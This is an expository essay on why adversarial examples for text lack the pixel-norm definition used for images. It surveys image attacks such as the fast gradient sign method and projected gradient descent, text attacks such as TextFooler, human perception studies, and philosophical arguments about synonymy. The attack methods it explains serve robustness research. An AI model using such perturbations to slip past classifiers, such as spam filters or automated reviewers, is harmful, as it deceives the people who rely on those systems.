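# Defining imperceptible change for text: why adversarial examples in language lack the definition used for images

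## Adversarial examples and the image definition of a small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the alteration, called a perturbation, should not change the correct answer. The best-known cases are photographs. A network correctly labels the animal in a picture, someone shifts the colour of each pixel by an amount too small to see, and the network then labels it as a different animal, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied the effect since 2013. Some treat it as a security problem, since spammers, for example, want filters to misclassify their messages. Others take it as a sign that a model with an excellent test score has not learned the concept behind the labels.

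Text models make the same kind of mistake. A model that classifies a film review as positive may classify it as negative after a few words are changed. For images, "a small change" has a standard meaning, usually a limit on how much each pixel's value may change. Text has no agreed equivalent, so anyone who attacks or defends a text model has to choose a criterion for when two texts are close enough. That choice determines which altered texts count as model errors. Many of the existing criteria borrow from the image definition, so this section starts with it.

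### Classifiers and the first adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the names of a thousand kinds of object. It receives an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Developers train the classifier on correctly labeled images, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

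Szegedy and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network give x + r that label. They required every value of x + r to stay between 0 and 1 so that the result was still an image. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that the network labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

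The errors depend on the direction of the change, not only its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still got 51% of them right. Perturbations they computed for that network were about a sixteenth as large and reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple arithmetic explanation for adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every input changes by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. Each value changes by only ε, but the total effect grows with the number of values, and an image has a great many. They argued that neural networks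 behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

The argument gave them a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each input value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

One such step, with ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

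### The definition, with one example worked through

Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its correct label and x′ for the altered input. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The left-hand condition of the formula is that the model errs, and the right-hand condition is that the altered input lies within a distance ε of the original. The inputs that satisfy the distance condition form the perturbation set. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes the phenomenon in these terms, as a wrong output at a very small ‖x − x′‖.

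The double bars stand for an Lp norm, one of a family of ways to measure the size of a numerical change. If a change moves three values by 3, 0 and −4, its L2 norm, or Euclidean length, is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. Its L-infinity norm, the largest absolute change to any single value, is 4.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8 levels in either direction on the 0-to-255 scale. If every value changes by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the change is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2 when values are scaled from 0 to 1. That is about 3% of the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, which is 388. Each value can still take up to 17 levels, so the bound permits as many as 17 to the power of 150,528 images, a number with about 185,000 digits.

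The figure of 8/255 is a convention for a particular kind of image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The choice of norm also affects which changes count as small. RobustBench has another CIFAR-10 ranking with an L2 bound of 0.5. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well over that bound. Changing a single value by half its range stays within the L2 bound but is about sixteen times the L-infinity bound of 8/255.

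### Three jobs for one number

The bound ε has three roles that are easy to confuse. It serves as a proxy for invisibility, implies that the correct label has not changed, and defines a space that attackers and defenders can search.

Goodfellow and colleagues tied invisibility to the precision of the image file. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to them. This argument covers only changes smaller than one level. A bound of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight levels, so it has to be justified by a claim about human eyesight. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made that claim explicitly in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They chose the permitted set to capture "perceptual similarity", took the L-infinity bound as a natural version of it, and left fuller notions of similarity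 to future research. The value of ε is a compromise, because a larger ε makes a misclassification more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a person to detect (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016). Experiments are needed to establish how closely pixel distance follows human vision.

To call the model's answer on x′ wrong, one has to know the right answer, and normally nobody looks at x′. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that imperceptibly tiny changes to an image do not normally change its class. Goodfellow and colleagues described a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" in place of a human labeller. An attack can therefore produce thousands of altered images without anyone having to label them. Croce and colleagues accordingly rely on values of ε at which the true label "should stay the same".

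Some images altered within the bound no longer match their original labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the altered CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model. From this small test, the researchers estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90% because of such mismatches.

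A bound can also be chosen to preserve an image's label without making the change invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which is a quarter of the range from black to white and which anyone would notice. They defended it on the grounds that each pixel in those images records little more than ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

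Searching is where the mathematical form pays off. Attacks treat pixel values as real numbers, and an L-infinity bound is a box around the original image, so an attacker need not try 17 to the power of 150,528 candidates. In projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the attacker takes a small step that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has strayed outside the box, and repeats. They wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

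minimise over the model's parameters the average of [ the maximum, over all permitted changes δ, of the loss on x + δ ]

The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimisation around it. Both problems use the same set of permitted changes. If the loss stays low enough for every change in the set, no attack within the set can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

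A shared set also makes results comparable. RobustBench runs the same ensemble of four attacks, AutoAttack, against every submitted model and records the robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly. This figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might find errors that these four miss. In an early version of the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255, the leading model, from March 2021, had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. Among the 98 models that Bunzel (2026) compared at the same bound in *VanillaBench*, the most robust reached 75.28%. It classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The newest of those 98 models date from 2024, so some three years of work on one tightly specified problem raised robust accuracy by about nine percentage points. That gain can be measured only because the dataset, bound and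 attack stayed the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the problem a "toy" that remains largely unsolved, but they also present it as well defined, with a norm that served as a proxy for visual similarity and let researchers compare methods numerically.

A proposed criterion for text should therefore keep readers from noticing the change, preserve the correct label, and define a set that an attacker can search and a defender can train against. A criterion may meet one of these requirements and fail the others.

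### Text as a model receives it

A computer stores text as a sequence of characters, and Unicode, the common standard, gives each character a number called a code point. The letter "a" is U+0061. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reports that Unicode has more than 150,000 characters. Software stores their code points as bytes. For example, "Hello world!" becomes twelve bytes beginning 48 65 6C 6C 6F (Shi, 2026, *Lecture 3*).

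Language models usually work with tokens, which are often pieces of words, because new words keep appearing and Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words. A common way to build the vocabulary of tokens is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A frequent word ends up as one token and a rare or misspelt one as several. Each token then gets an index number. Unlike brightness levels in an image, where 120 is close to 121, these numbers do not measure similarity, so token 120 has no particular relation to token 121. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), starts from this contrast between continuous pixel values and discrete text.

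To recover a notion of nearness, models replace each index with a word vector, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses get similar lists. This relies on linguists' observation in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. The simplest word vectors count how often other words occur nearby. In Jurafsky and Martin's Wikipedia counts for the neighbours "pie", "data" and "computer", "cherry" gets (442, 8, 2), "digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325). Modern models learn shorter vectors from data and adjust them to the context of each word. A sentence encoder turns a whole sentence into one vector, so that "The acting is superb" and "The performances are excellent" should have similar vectors although they share few letters.

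Two measures of closeness recur in the research on text. Edit distance works on the characters. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another:

- film → firm: one substitution, so the edit distance is 1.
- film → movie: four substitutions and one insertion, so the edit distance is 5.

Cosine similarity works on vectors. It is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and it ignores their lengths. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On the Wikipedia counts above:

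- digital and information: 0.996.
- cherry and information: 0.018.

The word "film" is closer to "firm" in edit distance but closer to "movie" in meaning. An attack on a text model usually applies one or more such measures as constraints, which are tests that an altered text must pass. A constraint might require the sentence vectors of the original and altered texts to have a cosine similarity above a threshold, such as at least 0.9. The attack accepts any text that passes every constraint, regardless of how a human reader would judge it.

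### The two tasks

Much of the experimental work uses two classification tasks, one of which is entailment. In this task, the model classifies whether a sentence called the hypothesis follows from another called the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the premise "Three children are playing football in a park", the hypothesis "Some children are outdoors" follows, "The park is empty" is a contradiction, and "The children are cousins" is neither. The attacker tries to change the model's answer by rewording one of the sentences without changing the logical relation between them.

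TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of an open-source library, describes an attack on a sentiment model, which classifies texts as positive or negative. The attack makes small changes to the spelling of words. The model misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews before any changes, which left 157 to attack. For 128 of these, the attack found an accepted text that the model got wrong, a success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. On average it altered 15.5% of the words, or about three in a nineteen-word review. The 81.5% is a rate of model errors only if those changes leave each review's verdict intact for a human reader, which the calculation does not test.

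## How well pixel distance matches what people see

Pixel distance is precise and easy to search over, but for years few researchers checked whether it matches what people see. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 followed earlier papers in doing so, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception well, and the rest gave no justification.

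Pixel distance can fail to match what people see in two ways, which Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) describe in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* as failures of necessity and sufficiency. A small distance is not necessary for looking alike if some images outside the distance bound still look like the original, and a defender who considers only images within the bound then overlooks attacks that nobody would notice. It is not sufficient if some images within the bound look different from the original. A researcher may then count a model as wrong, or train it to be wrong, on images that people would label differently from the original.

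### Images that look alike but lie far apart

Shifting a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L-infinity distance is then 1, the largest possible, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. Photographs have fewer such abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, but the L-infinity norm depends only on the pixel that changes most, so one sharp edge is enough to make the distance large.

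*Spatial* attacks exploit the mismatch between pixel distance and what people see. The attacker in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) searches for a combination of rotation, horizontal shift and vertical shift that makes the classifier err. Sharif and colleagues give the distances for two such 32-by-32-pixel images, a dog that a network classified as a cat and a horse that it classified as a truck. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the Euclidean distance was at least 15.83, and the largest single change was at least 0.87 of the full range. These distances are about 30 times RobustBench's bounds for images of this size, so neither image would count as an adversarial example under those bounds. Defences built for norm-bounded changes fail against spatial attacks.

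Changes of colour and texture can also be large in pixel terms with little effect on which image people prefer. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred the altered image to the original, with 0.5 meaning no preference. For an ordinary pixel-by-pixel attack, that share fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when the average L-infinity distance rose to about a third of the range of pixel values. It fell only from 0.476 to 0.437 for an attack that recolours the picture, and from 0.433 to 0.406 for one that alters textures.

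### Why a different norm does not help

Another Lp norm might match what people see better than L-infinity or L2 does. Sen and colleagues found a way to test all the Lp norms at once. They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and had them press a key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. Participants could go back to the original at any time. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed every attention check.

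Suppose a perturbation changes s values by a levels each. Its Lp norm is then

a · s^(1/p)

for any p above zero. Two perturbations with the same s and the same a therefore have the same size under every one of these norms, wherever in the picture the changed values are. If people notice one sooner than the other, none of the norms describes what they see.

Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values scattered at random across the cat photograph, and the median participant noticed at 62 levels. When they changed 288 red values around the cat's eyes instead, the median was 37. On the panda photograph, a change to all 268,203 values became visible at a median of 9.5 levels, but a change to only the 30,603 values in a central square became visible at 6, even though the first change includes the second. They suspect that the black-and-white animal made the square's border stand out.

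### Changes within the bound that alter the label

A visible change need not be a problem if people still give the image its original label. Sharif and colleagues therefore ran three studies in which a total of 399 people labeled 25 small images each. In each study, one group saw the originals, another saw ordinary adversarial examples made to fool a network, and a third saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the network. The images in the third group were at a similar or identical distance from the originals as the ordinary adversarial examples. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

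| Size of the change | Originals | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4% to 5% of pixels changed on average (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance of 6 (L2) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, largest change of 0.1 (L-infinity) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A team member made the misleading edits to the digits by hand. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm made both sets of altered images, and the pixel distance was the same for both, but people identified 79% of the images correctly in one L-infinity set and 36% in the other.

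These bounds are large by current standards. A change of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and a Euclidean distance of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's L2 bound. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, but add that attacks on the network might then fail too. They do not claim that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were visible. An attack aimed only at a network is not designed to make changes that matter to people, even when the bound allows them.

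In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual attack by looking for small changes that alter the correct label while the model's answer stays the same. They called the results invariance-based adversarial examples. Given a handwritten 8, their program searched the training images for the closest picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. If that was a 3, the program changed the 8 towards the 3 within the permitted distance. In the version that limits the number of changed pixels, successful attacks altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

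Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed only if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new digit. All evaluators gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% did for the other two. The attack that limits the number of altered pixels changed the label of 55% of images. The automatic L-infinity attack succeeded on 21% of images with a bound of 0.3 and on 37% with a bound of 0.4. The hand-made edits at 0.4 succeeded on 88%.

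One published defence came with a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that bound, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the evaluators only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, and for many of these digits the answer should have changed.

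Training for robustness made the problem worse. Among digits that people labeled differently after changes within a bound of 0.3, an undefended network's output matched the new label in 33% of cases, while the output of a network trained to resist L-infinity changes of 0.3 matched it in 0%.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that building a distance aligned with people's labels is as hard as solving the classification task. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new picture without error by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. This requirement is stricter than an attacker or defender needs, since it puts every picture of a dog closer to every other picture of a dog than to any picture of a cat. A criterion for small changes has to be right only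 near each image, but it still has to identify where the label changes, which is much of what the classifier is supposed to learn.

The bounds of 0.3 and 0.4 in this experiment let each pixel in a digit change by up to 76 and 102 brightness levels out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because they were the only images for which anyone had made models robust to changes that large. The evidence for photographs is more limited. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which an L-infinity change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Bartoldson and colleagues found mismatched labels at 8/255 in their small test.

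### Automatic scores meant to follow human vision

Many researchers have responded by replacing pixel distance with a score that should follow human vision more closely. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. Learned perceptual metrics such as LPIPS pass both images through a neural network and compare its internal responses, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. In *DASH*, which is typical of current practice, Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025) object that norm-bounded examples often fail to match human perception. They guide their own attack with SSIM and measure how imperceptible the results are with SSIM, LPIPS and a third automatic score.

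Early studies suggested that such scores have the same weaknesses. Sharif and colleagues found two pictures of different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, where 1 means identical, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.77. In the key-pressing experiment, Sen and colleagues found that neither SSIM nor the distance between a network's internal responses predicted when a change became visible. The plain L3 norm came closer, but it still varied considerably between kinds of change.

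The largest test, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), covered six attacks that do not restrict pixel changes to a small amount. Three alter colours, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". An attack would count as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. Real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03 across the six experiments, and altered ones between −1.69 and −0.52. None of the attacks met this standard. The smallest gap was 1.1, for an attack that fooled the model on only 8% of images.

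One of the six was the recolouring attack from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, whose images people had liked almost as well as the originals. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, its images averaged −1.67. The difference may be because they attacked a network already trained to resist L-infinity changes of 4/255, which probably forced the attack to use cruder colours.

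Fazlija and colleagues then compared the human ratings with 15 automatic metrics, including SSIM and LPIPS. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if a metric puts the images in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. TOPIQ, a metric based on a neural network, did best overall. Its correlation was 0.459 on the simplest attack, which only shifts hue and saturation, but ranged from −0.057 to 0.267 on the other five. No metric exceeded 0.3 on any of those five.

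The low correlations have more than one possible cause. Participants saw each image without its original, so they rated how suspicious it looked, whereas the metrics measured how much it differed from the original. A thoroughly recoloured wall can look natural to someone who never saw the first colour. The ratings are also noisy, because in three of the six experiments each altered image received only about two ratings on average. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the least conspicuous attack had about ten ratings per image and the best metric's correlation was still only 0.097.

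Since all six attacks make large changes, SCOOTER does not show that a very small pixel bound fails.

### How small a bound has to be

Data from Sen and colleagues give a rough estimate of how large a change must be before people see it. On the panda, a perturbation from the fast gradient sign method became visible to the median participant at a total change of 1,068,581 levels, or about 4 levels for each of the 268,203 values. RobustBench's L-infinity bound for ImageNet is also 4 levels. On the macaw, a perturbation from projected gradient descent became visible at a Euclidean distance of about 1,049, or a typical change of 2 levels per value. So a bound of 8/255 does not guarantee that a change is imperceptible in the strict sense, and even 4/255 is doubtful. However, these participants were looking for a change and could flip back to the original as often as they liked. Someone who glances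 at a single picture would presumably miss more.

Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that adversarial images can mislead people as well as networks when the people have limited viewing time. Sharif and colleagues point out that the perturbations in that experiment were larger than those in common use. If the result carries over to smaller perturbations, the label people give an altered image depends partly on how long they can look at it.

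A small bound on pixel distance is still usable as a sufficient condition for "looks the same". Two images within a few levels of each other at every pixel look the same, or so nearly the same that only a close comparison can distinguish them. A large distance, however, is a poor guide to whether two images look different. None of the label changes described above came from an L-infinity bound below 8/255, although none of those studies tried one. A researcher who doubts that a bound is small enough can lower it.

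Unlike a limit on pixel distance, a limit on edit distance can't be lowered until every change it allows is negligible. The smallest edit distance above zero is 1, and changing one letter is enough to turn "The flight is now boarding" into "The flight is not boarding".

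## Conceptual arguments: why sentences have no small change

Researchers can write the image definition down for text, and some still do. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), an attacker looks for an altered text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The distance d is hard to define for text. Anyone can compute an Lp norm from two lists of pixel values, but for text the paper describes d only as a distance that often takes meaning and grammar into account. Five arguments from language technology, linguistics and philosophy suggest that no single d will work for sentences as well as pixel distance works for images, though some of them prove less than they appear to.

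### One changed letter can be seen

Displayed text consists of characters, with no intermediate step between an "a" and a "b". The smallest edit substitutes, inserts or deletes one character, and a reader with both versions side by side can find it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) concludes that two different texts are "never entirely indistinguishable". A writing system works only if readers can tell its letters apart, whereas neighbouring brightness levels in a photograph can be too close for the eye to separate.

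The argument applies to text as it appears on the page or screen, so it does not cover edits that change the underlying character codes without changing the display.

It also assumes a reader who compares two versions, which few readers do. Someone who receives an email sees one version, once, and may well read past a transposed letter. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defines an adversarial example as imperceptible if people cannot distinguish it from the original and still label it correctly. No edit to displayed text meets the first condition under close comparison, though many might in ordinary reading.

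Researchers disagree about how conspicuous such edits are. Zhang and colleagues call changes to a text's characters or words obvious, and say a grammar checker would catch the invalid words. They consider such edits acceptable only when the purpose is to make a model more robust. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, describes the edits made by two character-level attacks as "minimal, often imperceptible". The first description fits a reader who is checking for errors, and the second fits one who is reading for content.

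So the argument rules out edits that are imperceptible in the strict sense, but it allows for edits that readers don't notice. How often edits go unnoticed is an empirical question. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) called for more studies in which people judge the grammar of altered texts or their similarity to the originals, because imperceptible changes to text are hard to make.

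### The size of an edit and the size of its effect

Small edits to text can change its meaning, and this is a bigger problem for the definition than their visibility. Take the sentence "The drug is now safe", which has 20 characters including spaces. If we use only the 26 letters and the space, and ignore capitals, 1,087 other strings are at an edit distance of 1 from it. Most are plain misspellings, such as "The drug is now sabe", but "The drug is not safe" is also among them and reverses the claim.

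Compare that edit with two others:

- "The drug is not safe": edit distance 1, one word changed, meaning reversed.
- "The medicine is now safe": edit distance 7, one word changed, meaning nearly the same.
- "The drug is safe now": edit distance 8, two words in new positions, meaning the same.

The reversal has the smallest edit distance of the three changes, so any threshold that accepts either harmless rewording also accepts the reversal. A threshold strict enough to reject the reversal would reject every edit. Counting changed words does not separate "not" from "medicine" either, because each replaces one word in five.

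Dividing by length does not help either. *Breaking the Reviewer* uses a modification rate, the amount of character change divided by the average length of the two texts. With edit distance as the amount of change, the reversal scores 5% (1/20) and the swap to "medicine" scores about 32% (7/22).

Other one-letter edits are harmless. Morris and colleagues show a sentiment classifier that changes its prediction when "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" becomes "Skip the films …". The change is a mistake, because a reader takes both sentences as advice to stay away. A classifier that changes its prediction when "now" becomes "not" is probably right to do so, even though that edit also has a distance of 1.

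*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two requirements, that the altered input resemble the original and that it keep the original label. The paper argues that for images, the first normally ensures the second, since a perturbed panda that still looks like the panda is still a panda. But adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its sentiment while leaving it looking otherwise the same. Without a separate requirement on the label, attacks on text would be trivial. An attacker could defeat a sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful", or a question-answering system by changing the year in the passage it consults, even though the model would be right to change its answer in both cases.

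Xu and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast between images and text, since pixel changes within a bound can also turn one handwritten digit into another. But a researcher can respond by lowering the bound.

The argument is decisive against measures that count characters or words. It does not apply to a measure of meaning, which could in principle put "not safe" far from "now safe" and "medicine" close to "drug". Existing measures may not do this, because opposites often occur in the same surroundings, as in "The acting is good" and "The acting is bad", and so can get similar word vectors. Some attacks therefore use adjusted vectors, which Morris and colleagues describe as designed to push synonyms together and antonyms apart.

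Text length also affects measures of meaning. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, notes that swapping one word changes a text's similarity score less as the text gets longer. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter for a short sentence than for a long review, where adding one "not" may hardly affect the score. TextFooler, a well-known attack, addresses this by comparing only a 15-word window around each change. This keeps the score sensitive, but it leaves out any context outside the window that would show what the changed word means.

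### Whether two expressions ever mean the same

One alternative to counting letters is to require that the altered text mean the same as the original, but philosophers have doubted for decades that this requirement is clear. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine asked what makes "No bachelor is married" true by virtue of meaning alone. The usual answer is that replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" gives a truth of logic. Quine objected that synonymy needs explaining just as much as truth by virtue of meaning does.

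Goodman (1949), in *On Likeness of Meaning*, went further and concluded that no two different expressions have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out his reasoning. He wanted a test that did not treat meanings as abstract objects, so he started with the idea that two terms have the same meaning if they apply to the same things. This test is too weak, because "unicorn" and "centaur" differ in meaning but both apply to nothing, and therefore to the same things.

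Goodman repaired the test by also comparing the longer terms that contain the original ones. Some pictures are unicorn-pictures and not centaur-pictures, so these longer terms apply to different things. Under the repaired test, two terms have the same meaning only if they apply to the same things and all their corresponding compounds do too.

No two different terms pass the repaired test. Even the standard synonyms "bachelor" and "unmarried man" fail it. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" describes nobody, but it is still a bachelor-description and not an unmarried-man-description. The compounds "bachelor-description" and "unmarried-man-description" therefore apply to different phrases. A similar phrase can be built for any two terms. Goodman accepted this result and replaced sameness of meaning with likeness of meaning, which comes in degrees. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man"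 are more alike in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur", because only contrived phrases of this kind separate them.

*A reconception of meaning*, a reply to Goodman, argues that his proof fails and that his method amounts to accepting contexts that quote the words themselves, which he officially rejected. The reply recommends accepting such contexts and keeps the idea of degrees: two expressions are alike in meaning to the extent that one can replace the other, with identical expressions at the end of the scale.

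Testing a sentiment classifier does not require settling that dispute, because film reviews do not contain phrases about bachelor-descriptions. But both sides treat similarity of meaning as a matter of degree that depends on which contexts one cares about. A rule that the altered text must "mean the same" therefore has an unstated threshold that somebody has to choose.

Linguists reach a similar conclusion from ordinary usage. Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, define absolute synonyms as words that could replace each other in any context without changing truth, effect or meaning. They judge such pairs to be very rare if they exist at all. They also complain that Quine and Goodman, by arguing that true synonymy is impossible, in effect dismissed all the weaker kinds. Those are what a thesaurus contains, and Edmonds and Hirst sort the differences into four groups:

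- *What the words describe.* A lie is a deliberate attempt to deceive, while a person may tell an untruth out of ignorance.
- *Style.* "Inebriated" is more formal than "drunk".
- *Attitude.* "Skinny" is unflattering, "slim" is a compliment and "thin" is neutral.
- *Fit with other words.* People pass away, but cattle do not.

Some of these differences matter to the two tasks used in most attack experiments. In entailment, the premise "The minister told a lie" supports the hypothesis "The minister meant to deceive someone". If an attacker replaces "lie" with "untruth", the hypothesis no longer follows, so the model should change its answer. In sentiment classification, the label is the writer's attitude, so replacing "slim" with "skinny" can matter even though both words describe the same figure. A thesaurus lists these words together because they have roughly the same meaning, which may not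 be enough for a task that requires finer distinctions.

### Small swaps that add up

If each replacement word meant exactly the same as the word before it, an attacker could make any number of replacements without changing a sentence's meaning. When the words are only similar, small differences can add up. For example, an attacker could change "riveting" in a description of a film's plot to "gripping", then "engaging", then "pleasant", then "passable". Each word is close in meaning to the one before it, but calling the plot "passable" no longer recommends the film.

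Small losses of meaning can also build up when an attacker changes several words in a sentence, each only once. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler changed a review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the attack's automatic constraints accepted the result. The example only partly shows accumulation, because "baffling" is a poor substitute for "riveting" even alone. "Sappy" is closer to "romantic", but it weakens the praise further.

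Checking each word swap in advance does not show that combinations of swaps preserve meaning. A sentence in which ten words each have five approved substitutes has 6 to the power of 10 versions, or about 60 million, which is too many to check by hand. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a software service with 68 kinds of edit meant to preserve meaning, and measures how well each kind does so. The service applies one edit per call, so users who want several must chain the calls. A good score for each kind of edit does not guarantee that a chain of five will preserve the meaning.

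An L-infinity bound limits how far an altered image can be from the original, however many steps the attacker took. An attacker of text can likewise compare each candidate with the original instead of the previous version. Morris does this in his own attacks and also forbids changing the same word twice. This stops gradual drift if the measure of meaning is reliable, so the adding-up argument is strongest against constraints that apply to one swap at a time.

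### The same meaning with a different label

Even a perfect measure of meaning would not always ensure that a change to a text leaves its correct label the same. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that decides whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with the older word "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

The example extends to any task in which the classifier has to judge wording, such as identifying an author, a dialect or a level of formality. Sentiment and entailment are different, because texts with the same meaning normally have the same label. Edmonds and Hirst count "underwear" in American English and "pants" in British English among the closest approaches to absolute synonymy. Swapping one for the other changes the evidence a program has for telling the two varieties apart.

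An edit can also change a sentence's meaning without changing its correct label. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" have opposite meanings, but a model that sorts articles into medicine, sport and politics should put both under medicine. If it puts the second under sport, it has made a mistake. The edit would therefore be a fair test of the model, even though any test of meaning preservation would reject it.

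*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines meaning preservation more exactly than most papers do. A text can have several interpretations, each with some probability, and an edit preserves meaning if it leaves those probabilities approximately unchanged. The change is measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities before and after the edit. Suppose that "I saw her duck" refers to a bird with probability 0.5 and to a sudden movement with probability 0.5, while "I saw her mallard" refers to a bird with probability 1. The total variation is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so replacing "duck" with "mallard" changes the meaning considerably, even though "mallard" fits one of the two readings.

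This definition handles ambiguity well. The paper also states that it excludes edits that change the correct label, but it does not do so for the classifier that dates English, because "why" and "wherefore" have the same interpretation and different labels. The definition also needs a number for "approximately", and a researcher would have to estimate the probabilities by asking people or using another model.

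Whether an edit preserves the label therefore depends on the task as well as the two texts. For this reason, Xu and colleagues list label preservation as a separate criterion. They offer automatic measures for their other criteria but leave this one to people, calling it "inherently a human decision". Image researchers carry the original label over automatically, which this criterion does not allow.

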